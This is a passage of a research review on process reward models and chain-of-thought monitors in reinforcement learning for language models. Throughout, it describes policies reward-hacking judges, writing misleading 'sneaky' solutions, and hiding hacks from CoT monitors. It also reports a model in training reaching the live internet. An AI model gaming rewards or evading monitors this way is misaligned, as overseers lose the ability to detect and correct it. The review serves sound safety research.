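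Habits learned through reward hacking can also carry over to new tasks. When the policy that had learned to name too many features was tested on real, public security rules, it again named nearly everything. It got the highest overall score of any version on those rules, 0.779, because naming everything happened to score well there even on the overall measure. The habit was visible only in the precision figure, 0.702.

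The most direct remedy for judge hacking is to replace the judge with an exact check wherever a program can perform one. In this experiment, the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. In school mathematics, a program could check every written sum and would reject 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. It would also catch most of the 54 arithmetic slips among the answers that fooled Wang's judges. The 127 answers with a wrong plan are harder to catch, because their sums can all be correct. Rejecting them requires understanding the question, which for now takes a language model or a person.

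## Does the reasoning improve, or only the score?

Studies often report better final accuracy from combining process scores with an answer key than from using the answer key alone. There is much less evidence that the reasoning steps become sounder. Most studies don't have an independent judge check the steps, and those that do tend to have it assess something other than soundness, such as how detailed the working is. In one experiment, a policy trained with step rewards taken from known calculations solved more problems than one trained with an outcome reward, but a small sample of its solutions contained more faulty reasoning.

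### Four results that get called improvement

The claim to test is that a policy trained with a monitor writes more valid steps on new problems than it would if trained with an outcome reward alone. Papers support this claim with four kinds of result, and each needs its own controls.

| Result | What else could explain it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Higher monitor score | The policy has learned what the judge likes | Answer key and a held-out judge |
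| Higher final accuracy | More compute, a lucky run or less varied output | Outcome-only run with equal compute, several seeds, greedy as well as sampled accuracy |
| More valid steps by an independent measure | Outcome rewards might do the same, or the judge might prefer a style | Held-out judge or human check, applied to the outcome-only policy too |
| Transfer to new problems | The test resembles the training data | Problems from another source, again with an outcome-only run |

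A higher monitor score is, by itself, very weak evidence that the reasoning has improved. Tiwari and colleagues' policy got a perfect score by writing a single sentence that didn't solve the problem.

Accuracy is harder to fake, but sampled accuracy can rise without the policy learning to solve anything new. Suppose a policy faces ten problems. On each of six, it gives the right answer 70% of the time. On each of the other four, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its sampled accuracy is 50%. If training only teaches it to give its most common answer every time, sampled accuracy rises to 60%, even though the policy is no closer to solving the four hard problems. Greedy accuracy, for which the policy always picks its most probable next token, would show little or no change. Wang's experiments showed a similar gap between the changes in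 sampled and greedy accuracy.

Counting valid steps can also mislead, because a policy's reasoning can look worse when it solves more problems. Suppose an outcome-only policy solves 50 problems and five of those solutions contain a wrong step, a rate of 10%. A monitor-trained policy solves the same 50 with only three flawed solutions, plus ten harder problems with five flawed solutions. Its overall rate is higher, at 8 in 60, or 13%. Comparing the policies only on problems that both solve removes this effect, but it also leaves out the harder problems, where flawed reasoning is most common.

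### An accurate step signal, with no monitor involved

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) tested step rewards that didn't need a language model to judge the steps. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, whose reference solutions spell out every calculation. A program compared each rollout's calculations with those in the reference. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, minus a penalty if the solution had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

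The accuracy figures below cover all 1,319 test problems. The last two columns cover 45 problems, 15 each of easy, medium and hard. A solution counts as sound if it has no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of sound solutions | Share of steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.13 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Outcome only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
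| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30 | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40 | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 0.64 |

Process rewards beat outcome rewards by ten points. The choice of test questions can't explain the gap, because with this many problems it would produce a standard error of only about two points. Differences between training runs might explain part of it, since each result comes from a single run. The mixture with 10% process reward did 4.5 points worse than the outcome reward alone, although larger shares of process reward helped. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but chance could also explain the drop. If chance can move a result by 4.5 points, the ten-point lead is less certain too. The gain over the untrained model overstates the effect of training, because the researchers describe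 that baseline as answering directly, without any working.

The process-only reward also contained most of the outcome reward. The last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution normally produces the answer, so a rollout that matched every step also had the right answer. In effect, the policy was graded against the reference solution, with partial credit for matching some of the steps. Partial credit helps a weak model in particular, because GRPO can still distinguish between five failed attempts if some got further than others. The experiment therefore shows how much an accurate step signal can add. It doesn't directly test a language-model monitor, which would have to judge "4 × 12 = 46" without seeing the reference calculation.

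Only about 10 of the process-only policy's 45 solutions were sound, compared with 18 after outcome-only training and 25 before any training. GPT-4o, which labelled the errors, often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in the process-only solutions. These solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-only policy. The results contradict the abstract, where Palandye and colleagues credit the process-only policy with more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference.

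The reward could plausibly explain this, because it checked each calculation separately. A solution could repeat steps or digress and still earn credit for the calculations that matched. But such padding should have lowered the policy's reward, and on these 45 problems its share of matching steps was indeed lower than before training. The policy was trained to raise exactly this share, so the drop is strange and may mean that the sample is unrepresentative. The mixture with 90% process reward had nearly the best accuracy and the largest number of sound solutions, but only two more than the untrained model.

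### Using scores to choose what the policy learns from

A developer can also keep process scores out of the reward and use them only to select rollouts. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a trained 7-billion-parameter PRM. Its method, PROF, samples eight rollouts per problem and keeps four, aiming for two right and two wrong. It keeps the right solutions with the highest average step scores and the wrong ones with the lowest. If six rollouts are right and two are wrong, PROF drops the four right ones with the lowest scores. The remaining four get their usual advantages from the answer key, +1 for each right solution and −1 for each wrong one.

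The PRM therefore can't make a wrong answer count as a good one or make an advantage larger. If all eight rollouts fail, the four that PROF keeps have equal rewards and the update is zero, whereas a PRM score added to the reward would determine the whole update. PROF also penalizes any solution with one step or with 30 or more. It drops these first among correct solutions and keeps them first among wrong ones, where training discourages them. This blocks the one-step solutions and extreme padding that policies have used to exploit other rewards.

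The table shows average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks. In the third column, the researchers added the average step score to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8.

| Policy | Outcome only | Score added to reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 23.9 |

The same PRM did harm when its scores were part of the reward but helped somewhat when they were used only to select solutions. With the scores in the reward, the 7-billion-parameter policy wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, and its output lost nearly all its variety. For the Llama policy, whose writing was less like the PRM's training text, PROF worked better when it filtered only the correct solutions (25.4%).

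PROF generated twice as many rollouts as the outcome-only run, which could by itself explain a gain of about two points. Ye and colleagues tested this by sampling the same number and dropping rollouts at random, which did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from using the scores to choose rollouts. The table reports averages over 16 sampled answers per problem but not greedy accuracy. Because the policy's output lost variety slightly faster with PROF than with GRPO, some of the gain may come from more consistent sampling rather than new ability, and greedy accuracy would help check this. AMC23, a set of 40 problems, contributes 1.3 points of the 7-billion-parameter policy's 1.8-point gain.

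Ye and colleagues tried to measure the reasoning in several ways, but none of the results establishes whether it improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found flawed reasoning in 30.1% of the solutions with correct answers that PROF had filtered out. Without the same figure for the solutions PROF kept, we can't tell whether it removes flawed reasoning more often than random filtering would. Claude also compared solutions from the two trained policies and preferred those from the PROF-trained one, but it was asked which had more complete and detailed steps. Detailed steps make a solution easier to check, but they can still be wrong.

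The most informative measure was how many of eight continuations sampled from each step reached the right answer. On problems that both policies had solved, continuations from PROF's steps did so more often on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. This measure does not depend on the PRM, but it estimates a step's chance of leading to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If each policy continued its own solutions, the measure would also favour whichever policy was better at finishing a problem.

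Selecting solutions with a PRM also helps only up to a point. When Ye and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 4 to 16 but still kept only four, accuracy rose at first and then fell. They attribute the decline to reward hacking. Stricter filtering makes the surviving solutions depend more on what the PRM scores highly.

### Using scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only for groups in which every rollout fails, which PROF leaves alone. It trained policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with eight rollouts per group, using ordinary GRPO when a group contained both right and wrong answers. If all eight were wrong, a trained 7-billion-parameter PRM scored the steps, and those scores alone determined the update. Before training, all eight would have been wrong on 46% of the MATH problems for the smaller policy and 42% for the larger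 one, so the PRM had plenty of influence on training.

Each step's credit is its return, the sum of its own score and all later ones. VeriGate standardises these sums over all the steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if every sum in a group rises by an equal amount, and argue that this makes the method harder to hack. The proof is correct, but a policy can change the sums only by changing the step scores. If some phrase raises every step's score by 0.1, the sum for a step with nine more steps after it rises by 1.0, while the sum for the last step rises by only 0.1. The early steps of long solutions therefore gain the most. PURE uses the lowest score instead of the sum because of this weakness.

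In their abstract, Agrawal and colleagues report average accuracy gains of about 20% and 12%. These figures are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one benchmark counts as 84%. In percentage points, average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one. The table shows the smaller policy's averages, calculated from the results for each benchmark.

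| Training method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, outcome only | 26.6 |
| PRM score of the whole solution, no answer key | 10.0 |
| The same score, but only for failed groups | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit for every group | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

VeriGate's lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, is only 1.2 points, smaller than its lead over plain GRPO, and Dr. GRPO does better on MATH-500 (44.4% against 41.6%). About 70% of VeriGate's gain over plain GRPO comes from one set of competition problems, AMC. The researchers report sampled accuracy without the spread between runs, so a difference of one or two points could be noise. Restricting the PRM to failed groups had a far larger effect, turning a reward that ruined the policy into one that slightly helped, even when the PRM's step scores were multiplied into a single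 number.

This is surprising, because a bad monitor is least constrained in a failed group. One reason may be that the other groups keep correcting the policy. If the policy learns an empty habit from failed problems, it will get wrong answers on problems it could otherwise solve, and its reward from the answer key will fall there.

Agrawal and colleagues also used a held-out PRM, which few of these studies do. They trained against a Qwen PRM and scored the solutions with both that PRM and *Math-Shepherd*'s. A policy trained on the whole-solution score got 0.51 from the Qwen PRM but only 0.03 from the held-out one. VeriGate's policy got 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy had clearly overfit to the Qwen PRM, and VeriGate's had done so much less. But without a score for an outcome-only policy, the comparison can't show that VeriGate improved the reasoning. It may only have avoided making it worse.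 Fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right in this test, so the PRMs were mostly scoring failed solutions.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps another model

A different check on reasoning is whether someone else can use it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy to write a plan for a problem and gave the plan to a frozen model from the same family, the executor, which wrote the final answer or program. Their method, TraceLift, uses the reward

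reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the executor's result passes the tests or matches the answer, and 0 if not. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 given by a judge trained on sound and deliberately damaged reasoning for 6,000 problems. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without it, each estimated from three attempts. If the executor succeeds in one of three attempts without the plan and in all three with it, the uplift is 0.67. A plan with a quality of 0.9 then earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.80. A plan of the same quality that doesn't change the executor's success rate earns at most 0.5. If a plan makes the executor do worse, a high quality score increases the penalty, which seems right for reasoning that is convincing but misleading.

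The comparison run used the same executor and rewarded only success. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks, averaged over three seeds.

| Policy | Code: success only | Code: TraceLift | Maths: success only | Maths: TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 | 34.5 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

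Han and colleagues controlled for more than the other studies here, using several seeds and having the policy write its plans greedily. TraceLift did better than the success-only run on all eight benchmarks for all three policies. Its plans were shorter (136 tokens on average against 166), so padding can't explain the gain. The runs had the same number of updates but not the same compute, since measuring the uplift takes extra executor runs. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline. When the researchers updated all of the Qwen2.5-7B policy's parameters instead of a small added set, TraceLift's lead in maths fell from 4.5 points to 1.8.

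It isn't clear how much the quality judge contributes. When the researchers kept its score but removed the uplift (the measured help to the executor), accuracy on code fell to 51.6%, slightly below the success-only run, so the judge didn't help by itself, even after special training. When they kept the product of quality and uplift but removed the success term, accuracy was 52.7%. Neither variant kept the uplift without the judge, so the uplift may account for the whole gain. The results are also sensitive to how the uplift is measured. Using five attempts instead of three should have made the measurement more accurate, but it reduced accuracy on code from 54.9% to 53.2%.

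An executor's success independently measures whether reasoning is useful, but it doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. A plan for a maths problem can help simply by containing the answer. The Qwen2.5-7B policy solved 70.2% of the maths problems without the executor and 69.2% with it, which suggests that the policy was doing most of the solving itself. Han and colleagues reasonably cite the 70.2% figure as evidence that the policy hadn't become dependent on its executor. A stronger test of the reasoning would be to give the plans to an executor that comes from a different model family and wasn't used in training.

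### How much outcome rewards change by themselves

Comparing a policy only with its untrained version can make any process reward look good, because training on outcome rewards also improves more than the final answers. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on maths problems with rewards based on the final answer. During training, they used ProcessBench to test how well the model could find the first wrong step in other models' solutions. Its ProcessBench scores rose together with its accuracy, and on the easier problems they rose sharply within the first 80 updates, often ahead of accuracy.

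Feng and colleagues conclude that process reward models may not be essential for complex reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Finding errors in someone else's solution is a different task from writing a solution without errors, and they didn't check whether the policy's own steps were valid. Some of the early rise may also come from a base model learning to state a verdict at all, as with Khalifa and colleagues' small judges.

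The study gives a reason to doubt small monitors on hard problems. Feng and colleagues sorted the ProcessBench problems by whether the judging model could solve them. Qwen2.5-32B judged 73% of the solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 31% when it couldn't. For DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, the figures were 82% and 69%. Harder problems may have solutions that are harder to judge, so the gap may not be entirely due to the judge's ability. Still, a monitor much weaker than its policy will often have to judge solutions to problems it can't solve.

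Strong models also misjudge their own work. On one competition problem, 19 of DeepSeek-R1's 64 solutions were right (30%). It approved 39 of the 64, and 10 of those were right (26%), so its approval was no better on this problem than picking a solution at random. Feng and colleagues present DeepSeek-R1's judgment as more reliable than that of QwQ-32B, which approved 55 solutions to the same problem, two of which were right.

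Outcome rewards can raise accuracy sharply without improving reasoning. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in which a policy has to work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons. Half of the puzzles were missing a link, so the right answer was "Unknown". A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 0.7% of the puzzles correctly before training and 50.0% after GRPO. It had learned to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for every puzzle without a solution and wrong for all the others. Policies with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters did the same. Scoring the two types of puzzle separately reveals this failure, which can't be seen in the overall accuracy.

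In that study, Liu and colleagues addressed the problem without a monitor by adding a known correct solution to every group of rollouts, so that failures could always be compared with something better. The same policy then solved 99.3% of the puzzles, including 99.3% of those with an answer. The 0.6- and 3-billion-parameter policies reached only 60.6% and 65.7%. This method requires complete worked solutions, but it deals with the same failed groups as VeriGate and leaves no judge for the policy to exploit. When such solutions exist, a study that claims hard problems require a monitor should compare the monitor with this method.

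### The studies side by side

The table below compares these results with earlier ones on the same question. None of the studies tests whether training with a small prompted monitor that scores steps without a checklist or answer key produces more valid steps than training with an outcome reward alone. Gains are in percentage points over that outcome-only baseline unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Monitor and size | Prompted or trained | Independent measure of reasoning | Result |
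|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | PRM, 7B, selects rollouts | Trained | Success of continuations; Claude 3.7 Sonnet on detail | Accuracy up 0.3 to 2.4; more detailed steps |
| Agrawal and colleagues | PRM, 7B, for failed groups only | Trained | A second PRM, without an outcome-only comparison | Accuracy up 3.0 and 1.6 |
| Han and colleagues | Quality judge combined with uplift | Trained | Success of a frozen executor, also used in training | Accuracy up 0.8 to 4.5 |
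| Palandye and colleagues | None; a program matches known calculations | Neither | Soundness of 45 solutions | Accuracy up 10.0; fewer sound solutions |
| Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | PRM, 7B | Trained | None | Accuracy up 2.7 to 5.0 with a tenth of the answers; collapse without any |
| Fan and colleagues (DM-PRM) | Jev 1.13, not a small model | Prompted | None; the environment checks success | Household tasks completed up from 66.3% to 90.0% |
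| Xie and colleagues | Judge, 4B, with a checklist by GPT-5 | Prompted | None for the 4B judge's policy | Accuracy up 3.7 |
| Hu and colleagues (SSC-GRPO) | The policy itself, 4B or 8B | Prompted | Errors on known facts, without an outcome-only comparison | Accuracy up 1.7 to 3.5; fewer such errors than before training |
| Nie and colleagues (FaithRL) | Qwen3-8B, with the source text | Prompted | Whether the source supports the answers | Large accuracy gain for one policy, small losses for two |
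| Wang | Judges of final answers, 0.6B to 8B | Prompted | None; an answer key checks accuracy | No clear gain over the untrained policy; large losses with weak judges |

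## Does rewarding the visible reasoning make it less useful for oversight?

Rewarding the visible reasoning can make it less useful for oversight, but most of the evidence concerns monitors that penalise signs of misbehaviour, and very little concerns monitors that check mathematics. A process monitor makes the policy's reward depend on its chain of thought. Safety teams read the same text to detect cheating or deception, and they want it free of reward pressure. Training that favours reasoning that looks good may produce such reasoning even if it doesn't reflect what the model is doing.

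"Useful" also has two meanings here, legible and monitorable. Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it and check the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is being deceptive. The solution "4 × 12 = 48. 48 − 10 = 38" is legible. It would be just as legible if the policy had copied 38 from a leaked answer key and written the sums afterwards, but an overseer could not detect the copying from it.

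### Training solutions to be easy to check

One argument for rewarding visible reasoning is that people need to be able to check a model's work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that training only for right answers can make this harder. They trained a large model on GSM8K and asked people to judge its solutions in limited time, who made nearly twice as many errors after heavy training as after lighter training.

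The researchers then trained the large model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns from solutions with known answers to predict whether a solution is right.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
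3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the wrong ones that convinced it.

Over the rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the reward did not include human judgements. So pressure from a small model can make text easier for people to check. However, the prover kept only about half of the accuracy gain that training for right answers alone had produced, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

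People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. Training text to convince a verifier therefore helps readers when the text is right but misleads them when it is wrong, so the reward needs an answer key. Unlike a process monitor, the verifier judged whole solutions. It also kept learning from its mistakes, whereas a prompted monitor stays frozen while the policy changes.

DeepSeek accepted a similar trade-off for the full R1 model. R1-Zero often mixed languages in its chain of thought, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The reward still applies to the chain of thought, even though a program can compute it without a judge.

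### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the reasoning

Policies can learn to satisfy a monitor while continuing the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI reported this in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), and Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found it in policies that wrote no chain of thought in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. If that happens, the developer can no longer detect the behaviour from the text.

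On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of such a run before continuing it, ideally with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that one guideline is to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring of it. Another is to tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Under these two guidelines, developers penalise what the model does and keep its reasoning as evidence.

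*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines OpenAI's guidelines and lists this item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". Taken literally, that would also rule out a process monitor that only checks algebra. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects them to change, so they are better treated as its current position than as a settled rule.

OpenAI still has models read the reasoning, but uses them to raise alarms. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged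 it within 15 minutes. Because the system examined more than the reasoning, this episode does not show how much the reasoning contributed to the detection.

Keeping reasoning that is used for oversight out of the reward is difficult in practice. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* says that the company avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, but accidentally graded a limited amount of reasoning in training that affected released models. OpenAI fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence of reduced monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. This is mildly reassuring about small amounts of exposure, but a process monitor would create much more by scoring the reasoning in every rollout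 throughout training.

OpenAI says it doesn't want the chain of thought graded, while DeepSeek reports having rewarded one superficial property of it. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned about process supervision and has authors from several developers, but it doesn't commit those companies to any practice.

### Reasoning can conceal a hack even when nobody grades it

Reasoning may still be uninformative when it is left ungraded. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested the effect of misspecified rewards that depend only on the output. Each of their three tasks had a true reward that matched the instruction and a misspecified reward that did not.

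| Task | True reward pays for | Misspecified reward pays for | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Staying within the limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Compare two responses that people rated equally | Equal scores | A score of 0.9 for the one by Google's Gemini | 0% | 93–100% |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing all ten tests | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

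The researchers trained three models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on each task. They trained each model twice from the same starting point, once with the misspecified reward and once, as a control, with the true reward. Both versions received identical prompts, so a monitor could not succeed by spotting a suspicious hint in the question. The control shows how often a model breaks the instruction without any incentive to do so. For example, some failures on the programming task are ordinary bugs.

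Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the instruction and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the rollouts that hacked the reward. On the word-limit task, models planned to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. On the programming task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor nothing to check.

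A combined score multiplies the share of the misaligned models' rollouts that the monitor flags by the share of the control models' rollouts that it doesn't flag. The average was 0.17 out of 1. A monitor that flagged half of all rollouts at random would score 0.25, although it would raise far more false alarms. A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, averaged 0.05. Neither monitor scored above 0.04 on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. A better monitor can't solve that problem, because the information isn't in the text.

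The title overstates one point, because monitorability stayed low throughout training instead of falling from a high level. A model that rarely hacks also gives a monitor little to detect. The tasks are artificial too, since few developers would reward a program for failing tests. But real tests are often incomplete, and removing the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted any instruction, did not solve the problem. The average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23 on that task, although one of the three models became easier to monitor.

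None of these rewards came from a process monitor, because none depended on the chain of thought. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about whether process rewards do harm. It weakens the assumption that reasoning stays informative as long as nobody grades it, but it doesn't show that grading the reasoning would help.

OpenAI, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Both results can be right, because OpenAI's finding concerns its ordinary training, while Yan and Hewitt deliberately rewarded their models for doing something other than what the prompt asked. Monitorability could also decline on particular tasks without a noticeable change in the average. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment,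 which should make a decline easier to catch.

### Useful reasoning may still reveal little

Yan and Hewitt also tested how much the uninformative reasoning influenced outputs. They had the original, untrained models write outputs from the misaligned models' reasoning. On the word-limit task, the untrained models then exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of cases, although they had rarely done so before. The reasoning evidently contained enough to produce the behaviour, such as a long list of topics to cover, even though the monitor often failed to recognise it. TraceLift's test of whether a plan helps another model would therefore be a poor measure of monitorability, because reasoning can change another model's output without helping an overseer see what is wrong with it.

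The researchers made the reasoning more revealing without scoring it. A language model compared outputs that had earned different rewards and described what seemed to earn a high reward. The researchers then restarted training and included this description in the prompt for half of the rollouts. The update trained the model to produce the same reasoning and output without the description, so that it would state the objective on its own.

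After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking rollouts, up from 18%. The models still hacked in 79% of rollouts, down from 87%, so the training did more to expose hacking than to reduce it. False alarms also increased, especially on the comparison task. The true reward function for that task rewarded equal scores, and the monitor flagged a correctly trained model once it wrote that it was aiming for a tie regardless of quality.

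This complicates the advice to leave the chain of thought alone. The method trains the policy to write different reasoning, which is more useful for oversight, at least on these tasks. The effect seems to depend on whether training favours saying more or less about the objective, so a developer who uses a process monitor should check which one its scores favour.

### Checking mathematics is different from policing intent

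Yan and Hewitt cite work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), which found that chains of thought can become obfuscated when the reward on the reasoning conflicts with the reward on the output. The two conflict when, for example, the outcome reward encourages an unwanted behaviour and a monitor penalises reasoning that mentions it. They mostly agree when the monitor checks whether steps such as "4 × 12 = 46" are correct, because valid steps are usually the most dependable way to reach a right answer. By this argument, a mathematics monitor should carry less risk of obfuscation than one that penalises signs of bad intent.

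Rewarding valid steps can still make the reasoning less useful for oversight. On a familiar problem, the policy may arrive at the answer before it writes any working. The reward then reinforces a tidy derivation that played no part in finding the answer. Rewards for consistency have a similar weakness, because a chain of thought can match the answer without having produced it. Penalties for wrong steps can also remove false starts and doubts from the text. These make a proof messier, but they help an overseer see where the policy was unsure and what it tried first.

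When a policy hacks a mathematics judge, the damage can be easy to notice, as with the empty replies in PURE and *Reward Under Attack*. It is harder to tell whether training has made the reasoning a less reliable guide to the policy's behaviour, because accuracy could rise and the steps could look sound either way.

Researchers who trained policies on step scores measured accuracy, and some measured the soundness of the steps, but they did not test whether a separate monitor could still detect misbehaviour. The studies that did test detection mostly penalised suspicious reasoning or graded only the output. Researchers could test the effect of step scores by training two copies of a policy on mathematics, one rewarded using an answer key alone and the other using an answer key and a process monitor, and then training both on Yan and Hewitt's programming task. If a separate monitor caught the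 same share of hacks in both, there would be much less reason to avoid using process monitors to score the chain of thought in mathematics training.

Until then, a cautious developer could let the policy reason freely and have the monitor score only the written solution that follows. Readers could check the working in that solution, and the private reasoning would not be scored directly. The separation would be imperfect because the same model writes both texts. Yan and Hewitt cite Drori and colleagues (2025), who found that supervising the output alone can obfuscate the chain of thought. The monitor would also be less useful for training, because a polished solution omits most of the search that led to it, so the monitor could no longer identify which steps of that search deserved credit.
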